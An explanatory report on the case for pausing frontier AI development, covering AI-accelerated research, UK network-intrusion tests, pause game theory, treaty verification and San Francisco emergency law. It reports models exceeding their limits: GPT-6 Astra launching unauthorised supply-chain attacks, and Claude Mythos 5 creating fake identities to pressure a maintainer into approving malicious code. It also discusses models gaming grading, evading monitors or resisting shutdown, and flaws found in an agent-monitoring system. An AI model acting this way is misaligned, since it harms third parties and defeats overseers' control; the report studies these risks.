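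Cotra worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total has doubled from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three times as much as before.

Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model treats these as equally important, so if computing power stays the same, progress in methods grows with the square root of the work. Tripling that progress would then take nine times as much work. She put the range at four to nine times, then raised her guess to about ten because easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speed-up of about 12 times in their own work.

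The result depends heavily on the starting figure. METR found a figure of 1.4 when it included all developers' models, and with that figure the same steps give 1.8 times as much progress from methods and only about three times as much work. Staff estimates of their own productivity are also a weak check, because people can easily misjudge how long a job would have taken without help.

Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. The extrapolation is naive because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and one year of acceleration does not guarantee another. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted details of the bottlenecks, so the public cannot judge how thorough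 the search was.

METR's estimate strengthens the marchers' case even if progress accelerates no further. By that estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. If safety researchers need a fixed amount of time to understand a model, AI development now gets about twice as far before they finish, unless AI speeds up their work as well.

### The British hacking tests

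On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security specialists had reviewed the design and that nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. The institute had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026)).

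This was rapid progress. In April the AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, easier network. It reached the end in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The December test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the head start alone was not enough. The lack of a security team probably matters more, since Hugging Face ended a real attack by noticing it.

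The result is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. But it does show that safeguards and alert defenders may be all that prevents such a model from breaking into a well-protected company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Anyone who stole a model like this or disabled its safeguards could launch skilled attacks on hospitals and power companies at very low cost. A pause would give defenders time to catch up before stronger models arrived, but it would not remove the danger from the models that already exist.

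### From overstepping instructions to taking control

In the Zero Energy test, the models did what the AI Security Institute wanted. On 28 September the institute reported that in another evaluation, GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's programs depend on, without permission. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, although OpenAI had praised it for respecting the boundaries of its tasks.

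Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4 percent. The drop is reassuring and suggests that much of the behavior came from gaps in the instructions. But the two remaining runs broke an explicit rule, and even a small failure rate can matter when companies run agents on millions of tasks.

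At least one of the institute's own tests affected a real person. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintains a software project into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, Bot Mutiny reports. In October the institute described changes to its evaluation security and the work that remained. A leading company and a government body set up to study these risks had therefore both had trouble keeping agents inside a test. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had trouble staying within authorised tasks, suggests that better training had not solved the problem by autumn.

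To take control, an agent would have to do considerably more. It would need to hide from the people and software monitoring it, or keep running after they noticed. It would also need computers to run on and have to withstand a response from companies and governments.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents, as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Such vulnerabilities would make a takeover easier, but finding them doesn't show that a model could have used them to escape permanently. No published incident has involved an agent that its operators tried and failed to stop.

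The belief that AI could soon take control is a projection from two trends. Models are becoming more capable, and developers have not stopped them from overstepping their limits. The projection is reasonable, but strong evidence for these trends does not show that AI is close to taking control.

### What the experts expect

Expert forecasts range from an AI takeover within a few years to AI needing decades just to match top professionals at every office job. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May poll of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a much more urgent view at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Forbes Australia reported. The same month, Benjamin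 Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Who | When | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century |
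| Median superforecaster, same panel | April–May 2026 | The same milestone by 2047 |
| METR | November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation |
| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027; near-full automation plausible by the end of that year |
| Christiano | November 2026 | "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" |

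These people were not all answering the same question. The panel's milestone requires AI to excel in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so it is reached only when AI excels in the last of them. An AI system could automate research, or cause a disaster, long before it became an outstanding judge or therapist. METR assessed models that already existed, while Christiano was discussing future ones. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well, whether or not they help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. The word "high" can mean 20 percent to one listener and 80 percent to another.

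The panel also answered before the Hugging Face attack and METR's study, and its members may since have changed their minds. They have reason to, given how recent forecasts have turned out. In October, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

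People close to the subject made the same mistake. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration. Earlier in the year, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that it was "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* had described AI that could match human researchers on months-long projects as possible "in under a decade" if trends held.

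This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that put AI capabilities far in the future, but a much weaker reason to believe predictions of a takeover. Forecasters underestimated test scores and revenue, which are easy to measure, whereas the deadline for Christiano's warning has not arrived. Someone who predicted every benchmark correctly could still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

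The case for stopping now therefore depends more on how long preparation will take than on what today's models can do. If safeguards need several years and AI research is already moving at double speed, Grace's warning against waiting for certainty is much more persuasive. If the acceleration fades, or safety research speeds up just as much, a later and better-planned pause becomes more feasible.

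### Evidence that would change the picture

A repeat of METR's study would be especially useful. If it found progress at three or four times the old rate, with AI running important parts of training by itself, the argument for an early pause would be much stronger. The argument would be weaker if progress had slowed towards the old rate, or if high scores on well-specified tasks did little to improve messy, real research. Either result would be more convincing if Anthropic let independent experts, or Congress, see the evidence it removed from the first study.

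The hacking tests need to include defenders. A model that could beat an experienced security team while its own public safeguards were switched on would be far more alarming than one that broke into an unguarded network. If ordinary security teams reliably detected and expelled such models, the December result would look more like a warning to improve security than a reason to stop training.

The key measure of obedience is how often models break an explicit rule. Two runs in 500 is low. If more capable models broke rules more often, that would suggest training was failing to keep up with their abilities. A rate that stayed near zero over many thousands of runs, including real work that a model could not mistake for a test, would be a good reason for confidence.

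The most serious sign of danger would be an agent that hid its actions from its monitors or kept running after its operators tried to shut it down. One well-documented case outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour should make even a sceptic more concerned. Reassuring evidence will take longer to gather, because outside teams would need to try repeatedly to defeat the companies' monitoring and shutdown systems, using the strongest unreleased models, and keep failing.

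## Could a pause hold between rival companies and countries?

In March, Stop The AI Race asked executives for a conditional promise because, it said, slowing down takes "coordination, not unilateral action". A small example from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, shows why the request was sensible and how such a promise could fail.

### Two companies and a promise

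Suppose two equally strong AI companies, A and B, must each choose between pausing and racing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, using illustrative numbers.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies would rather pause together than race together. But if B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Without promises, both race and get 2 each.

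Now suppose A makes a binding promise, which B can see, to pause if B pauses and to race otherwise. B will then get 4 if it pauses and 2 if it races, so it has a selfish reason to pause. If B pauses, A also gets 4, instead of the 2 it would have got without the promise. If B races anyway, A races too and still gets 2.

Refusing would be better for A only if B were going to pause whatever A did, because A could then race alone and get 5. A self-interested B would never do that, so the promise cannot leave A worse off than refusing, and it may leave A much better off.

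This helps the marchers' case against executives who say they want to slow down but won't commit. However, it works only if the promise is binding. An executive who answers a question at Davos can change his mind later, and Anthropic had already withdrawn a written commitment. The promise must also fix when the pause starts, or each company could keep racing while it waited for the other.

### Cheating in secret

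A company might also sign the agreement and then secretly break it. The Anthropic Institute's statement on pausing, which Sloan quotes, mentions the danger that a bad actor could use a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret".

Suppose B pretends to pause but keeps training. Inspectors catch it with probability p, and both companies then race. B gets 5 if it escapes detection and 2 if it doesn't, so on average cheating is worth:

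5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p

Honest pausing is worth 4, and cheating is worth 5 − 3p, where p is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. Cheating is therefore worth less than honest pausing only when p is more than one third. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, for example, cheating is worth 3.5.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, solved a more elaborate game between two countries and found that a detection rate of about 32 percent would deter cheating. His payoffs were also illustrative and happen to have similar proportions to the ones above, so his result doesn't confirm that one third is the right figure for the real world.

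The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 10, because the first company to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else, inspectors would have to catch more than three quarters of cheats. If a joint race were worth −10, because it might well end in catastrophe, catching more than one in fifteen would be enough. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" resembles the first case, and the marchers' fears resemble the second. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much inspection a pause needs.

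*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to pause as long as the other does. In the example, racing alone would then be worth less than 4, perhaps because the lone racer could lose control of its own system. Neither side would want to cheat, and even imperfect inspections could give both enough confidence to stop. But both governments would have to believe that winning the race would be worse than not running it, and the White House has shown no sign of believing this.

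At Gan's threshold, most cheats would be deterred, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. A government that thought a rival's success would be disastrous would want a much better chance of stopping it.

### What the example leaves out

The marchers' July condition required every major AI company and China to agree, so a single refusal would cancel the pause. If ten companies each had an independent 95 percent chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 60 percent of the time. Companies could instead promise to pause once most of their rivals had joined, but they would then have to accept that some rivals would not pause.

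A joint pause also preserves the leader's advantage, which a follower may not want to accept. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and initially makes 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn as the gap closed.

Both countries keep acquiring chips during Gan's pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. If the follower starts cheating after one year, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, in 5.7 months. The later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond, so the leader needs more inspections. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving their cost extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement.

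These dates come from assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts. But any pause that lets computing power grow will face the same problem. Rivals that are closer together have even less time. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Finally, companies and countries may disagree about what they have promised to stop. Before the September summit between the United States and China, the consultant Paul Triolo expected negotiators to try to agree on the meaning of basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. If one side defines the term by training computation and the other by test scores, one can believe it is complying while the other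 sees a violation.

### What inspectors would count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares's organisation, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes counting training runs, chips and the places that house them.

The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It prohibits runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train another one on that scale. The treaty is therefore much stricter than the marchers' pause, which would stop only models more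 powerful than today's best.

Inspectors can't see arithmetic operations from outside a building, so governments would also have to find the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each H100 performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit. A secret project would need many more chips to finish quickly.

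Finding the chips is a large task. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings that housed only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a secret project needs only thousands of chips, and Epoch AI could not trace the owners of 4.5 million.

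The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. A pause that lets people keep using ChatGPT and Claude also leaves data centres running, so inspectors must be able to distinguish serving customers from training a new model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four checks:

- The company really produced its models and their outputs in the way it declared.
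- The models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- The known data centres did no other work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

For the first check, inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run on a secure computer and compare the results. Power meters could help with the third, by showing whether the data centre used more electricity than its declared work required. Baker and colleagues describe six methods, which differ greatly in how ready they are:

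| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Work that differs from the company's declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computation that the company did not declare | Unsolved technical problems |
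| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Staff may be loyal to the project |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites and secret plans | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

Governments could begin using the last three with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues thought a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress on them. A pause that began soon would therefore depend mainly on the methods that rely on people.

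### Who would inspect, and what they could miss

Under the draft treaty, a council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Each country could also use its own intelligence agencies, which matters because neither would trust inspectors the other controlled.

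One precedent, cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), is from 1987, when Washington and Moscow each opened missile sites to inspectors from the other side. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), countries could arrange joint monitoring of data centre entrances and perimeters in less than two years, using fences and cameras that are often already there. That would help inspectors notice if someone removed chips, but not if someone misused them inside the building.

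A pause between American companies would be easier to check. The companies operate under the same courts, their employees often move between them, and a government could order them to admit inspectors. The independent auditors the marchers wanted in March, the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed and the third parties in the legislators' letter could all serve as inspectors.

A small site is the easiest thing to hide. Cooling equipment often reveals a large data centre, but a small one looks much like any other building. The number of buildings to search also grows as the limit falls. If governments could control all new chips, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

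Ideas are harder still to control because a researcher can find a better training method without a large data centre. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some research, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce those limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking such limits, including ways to find covert projects, but no single method would be enough.

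Inspection may also expose trade secrets or military work, and a government may decide that this is more dangerous than leaving a rival unchecked. Gan's calculation leaves out this risk, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which such a system works and the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume five years later. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only on audited computers.

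The AI Futures Project put a covert project's chance of winning in this scenario at less than 10 percent, since it would have to both stay hidden and progress quickly. A reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow America down. The objection is partly right. In the two-company example, a cheat gets at least 2, so signing and cheating is never worse than refusing to sign. But keeping the agreement is worth 4, while cheating with a 10 percent chance of success is worth only 2.3.

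### Rivals a few months behind

The most common objection in Washington is that China would use an American pause to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months. Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company might reach the same level about six months into a pause by the United States alone. Gan's estimate is longer, at 12 months, because he assumes the follower loses its main source of progress when the leader stops. Under all three estimates, the United States could pause alone only briefly before losing its lead.

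The marchers' July demand avoids this problem, since no company would have to stop until China did. But China would be hard to persuade. A pause would leave it in second place, and it might suspect that was the purpose. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators saw American interest in AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. American politicians would be just as suspicious of a Chinese proposal to stop.

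China would also gain from an agreement, because its developers have less access to advanced chips and the United States would otherwise be able to pull further ahead. Both countries would avoid an accident that neither could contain. Whether this is enough depends on how seriously the Chinese leadership takes the danger, and its public statements in favour of AI safety are weak evidence of that.

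Even an agreement between both countries would not last indefinitely if everyone else could continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues expected the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their proposed treaty would control chip exports, then allow sanctions and, if necessary, further action to disrupt a dangerous project. These measures could themselves lead to conflict, especially with a country that had never signed.

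Open-weight models, often called open-source, create another problem. Their developers need large numbers of chips too, so inspectors could find and stop a training run that went beyond the frontier. But the marchers' pause would let developers who are behind catch up. After some months, people might be able to download models as capable as GPT-6 Astra and remove their safeguards. The draft treaty would prevent much of this because its limit is below the scale of current models, but it would also disrupt the normal work of many more companies.

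### Cheaper training

Limits on computation become weaker as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which the draft treaty requires any monitoring.

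Progress can also come suddenly. The same researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. An equally important discovery during a pause could make the limit too high.

Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to inspect ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they accept it here because they see no other way to keep a limit effective.

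Rapid progress in 2026 has made their solution harder to apply. They wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate much of AI research, and warned that governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. METR has since found that AI is probably responsible for much of the acceleration at Anthropic. A laboratory could obey a limit on training and still have its existing models search for better methods. A pause now would need rules for that work, which is harder to inspect than a training run because it can look like ordinary programming.

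### When the pause ends

Critics also fear a sudden jump in capability after a pause, since companies that keep buying chips and collecting ideas during it can train a much more powerful model as soon as it ends. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which gives 16 times as much after two years. In his model, research at the same level of capability would then move about four times as fast as before.

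The jump would not necessarily cancel the benefit. Gan's model includes the growth in computing power, and a two-year joint pause still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent because safety researchers have had time to work. But this assumes that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human experts. If the other country continues its own, less careful programme, the chance after the same pause is 79 percent. These percentages depend on assumptions about the original danger and are not estimates of it, but they show how much the value of a pause can depend on what happens afterwards.

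One remedy, which Finke proposes, is to end the pause gradually by raising the permitted amount of computation in steps. Governments could stop at each step to test the models, and could limit purchases of new chips during the pause so that less computing power was available when it ended. Chip makers would strongly resist limits on purchases, since they could otherwise keep selling chips during a pause that left existing models in use.

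Somebody must also decide when it is safe to resume. The marchers have not said how they would decide. Finke studied treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, climate and other subjects, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the countries still couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

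Finke would let a country withdraw after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about that long, so the other countries would have time to respond to a new competitor. Governments are more willing to sign an agreement they can leave, but they may also decide to leave it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003.

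Scher and colleagues would keep the pause in place, possibly for decades, until certain conditions were met. The conditions they suggest include a safety field with years of proven success, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. People who want to resume development would have to prove that it is safe, whereas Finke's plan would require people who want to continue the pause to win an agreement to extend it. A fixed end date is easier to negotiate, but it also lets companies know when to prepare for the next race.

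### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have not come close to a pause. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to create a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He would probably see an international inspectorate as a step in that direction.

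Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, five days after Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco for a treaty between them. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

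The Chinese account was less specific. In the state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump suggested cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The report does not mention the military agreement that Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Trump also repeated his opposition to global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

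An agreement about military decisions covers how AI is used, so both countries could honour it while training new models as fast as they liked. It doesn't limit chips or computation or require inspections. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week.

The talks may still be useful. Scher and colleagues expect countries to reach the treaty they propose in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. A working incident channel would let one government ask about a suspicious data centre before it assumed a violation and resumed the race. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

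### A pause in one city

Unlike a conditional promise, the order that the marchers wanted from San Francisco in September would require OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work in the city whatever their rivals did. In the example, they would be in A's position, while Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would be in B's. If A has to pause, B gets 4 by pausing and 5 by racing, so B would race and A would get 1, the worst result in the table.

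If the city could enforce it, the order would have an advantage over a voluntary promise, because it would stop OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time and neither could gain by continuing while the other paused. It would not solve the same problem between these two leading companies and everyone else.

A pause by one side can sometimes reduce danger. In Gan's model, if the leading country pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. That result requires the whole country to pause. If only two San Francisco companies paused, other companies would keep advancing the frontier, and followers could keep learning from them.

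The marchers could have asked for an order that took effect only once the other places with leading AI companies adopted the same rule. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had much less reason to fear losing their position. But such an order would probably not have stopped any training that autumn, and the marchers came to City Hall because they thought there was no time to wait for everyone else.

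## Could San Francisco declare an AI emergency and stop frontier development?

San Francisco's mayor and supervisors can call AI an emergency, and they might be able to proclaim one under California law. But a proclamation almost certainly would not let them stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training new models. A 2025 state law bars cities from making rules on that subject, and most of the computers used for training are in other states.

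### What the marchers asked for

In his post of 15 September, Trazzi wanted the city's leaders to declare an "AI Emergency" and impose a "full pacing" on the companies' frontier work there. In the post, he did not name a law that would allow this, or say how long the order should last or which work the companies would have to stop.

He turned to the city because the federal government had not acted on Amodei's and Altman's appeals. San Francisco's government is also the nearest one with any power over their companies.

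The executives' appeals support the demand less than they seem to, because Amodei and Altman wanted rules that would bind all their competitors, and a city order could not do that. Federal inaction may make it more desirable for the city to act, but it doesn't give the city new powers.

The city could declare an emergency, as the marchers demand, without stopping frontier development. A declaration alone would require little of the city and might attract attention around the world. To enforce a stop, the city would need a legal basis strong enough to survive a lawsuit from two of its richest companies.

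### Stop AI's separate campaign at City Hall

Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban, had turned to City Hall before Trazzi did. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes a press conference there with about 20 protesters. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's lead organisers, announced that a judge had sentenced her to two weeks in jail, starting on 14 August, for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in February 2025. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from the company's headquarters.

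Kaufmyn said the group had already begun shifting its attention from executives to legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over all the supervisors, especially Board president Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from her years as a professor and labour organiser at City College.

Stop AI also urged people to speak during public comment at the Board's meeting on Tuesday 15 September, the day Trazzi posted his call to march. Speakers can raise subjects that are not on the agenda, but California's open meetings law normally prevents the Board from acting on them that day.

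A local emergency is temporary by law, so an emergency order suits Trazzi's pause better than it suits Stop AI's ban.

### Would a risk from AI count as an emergency?

California defines a local emergency in section 8558 of the California Government Code. The definition has three parts:

- Conditions of disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property" exist within the city's limits.
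- They result from a cause such as fire, flood, epidemic, riot or cyberterrorism, or from "other conditions". Labour disputes do not count.
- They are, or are likely to be, too much for the city to control with its own staff and equipment, and they require the combined forces of other local governments.

The cause is the easiest part of the definition to satisfy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) added cyberterrorism to the list of causes, so a cyberattack by criminals using a powerful model could qualify without anyone having to argue for a new kind of disaster. The list also includes "other conditions," which is a broad phrase. In 2008 a California appeal court accepted prison overcrowding as grounds for a state of emergency, which is defined much like a local emergency. Overcrowding is neither sudden nor natural, so a court might accept AI too.

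The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 986* (2025) would have added landslides and climate change to the list in section 8558, but neither was in the text in November 2026. A company's lawyers could argue that legislators did not want slow or uncertain dangers to count. That argument is weak because bills fail for many reasons and the phrase "other conditions" may already cover landslides and climate change.

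Showing that extreme peril exists in San Francisco would be much harder. On the day of the march, AI was not known to have damaged any hospital, power station or neighbourhood in the city. The attack on Hugging Face had done little harm as far as anyone knew, and none that amounted to a disaster in San Francisco.

The marchers' best answer is that the law does not always require a disaster to have happened. Its list of emergency conditions includes a warning from the Governor that scientists have predicted an earthquake or a volcanic eruption. Chapter 7 of the city's Administrative Code goes further and lets the mayor proclaim the "existence or threatened existence" of a local emergency.

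But an earthquake warning comes from the Governor and concerns a known hazard in a particular place, while the marchers' warning is about models that companies have not yet built. In court, the companies could cite forecasters who expect AI to take decades to match the best professionals. The city could quote Amodei and Altman on why development needs to slow down, which would be awkward for the companies, but neither man had said that San Francisco was in extreme peril that week.

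The requirement for help from other local governments fits some AI dangers better than others. If a cyberattack shut down the city's hospitals, neighbouring counties could take in patients and lend technicians. Oakland, across the bay, declared a local emergency in February 2023 after a ransomware attack disabled many of its computer systems. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, it is hard to see how neighbouring counties could help.

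State guidance is also written for emergencies that have already happened. In its *Proclamation Process*, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) advises cities to issue a proclamation within 10 days of the incident. A city that wants state money must also estimate the damage. San Francisco could ignore both points if it wanted only the power to issue orders, but they show that officials normally use these proclamations to respond to an incident and seek state money.

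A legal opinion from the state attorney general's office contains support for both sides. In *County Declared Local Emergency*, Deukmejian and Roche (1979) concluded that a county's emergency rules bind the cities inside it. They observed that every example in the state's list was a condition that "does not respect political boundaries", which is also true of AI. But they also wrote that governments should handle an emergency at a level "commensurate with the area involved and threatened". If the whole world is in danger, this suggests that a city of about 800,000 people is the wrong level.

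A proclamation about an imminent cyberattack on the city's hospitals or utilities could probably survive a challenge. A proclamation about what the next generation of models might do would be much more vulnerable, even if the mayor and all the supervisors supported it.

### Who would have to agree, and for how long

Section 8630 of the California Government Code allows only a city's governing body, or an official it has designated by ordinance, to proclaim a local emergency. San Francisco has designated the mayor. His proclamation lapses after seven days unless the Board of Supervisors ratifies it.

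Section 3.100 of the city's charter lets the mayor command the aid of other people and "do whatever else the Mayor may deem necessary to meet the emergency" when an emergency threatens "the lives, property or welfare" of the city or its citizens. The text is in the City and County of San Francisco's *Article III*.

The same section requires the Board to agree both to the declaration and to what the mayor does under it, so the marchers were right to address both the mayor and the Board. With all 11 supervisors available, he would need six votes. The usual public notice rules don't apply, so the mayor and a willing Board could act within a day.

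The *Strengthening Executive Branch Accountability Initiative Act*, a measure on San Francisco's November 2026 ballot, proposed to give the mayor more control over city departments. It would not change the emergency clause, so the legal position is the same whether or not it passed.

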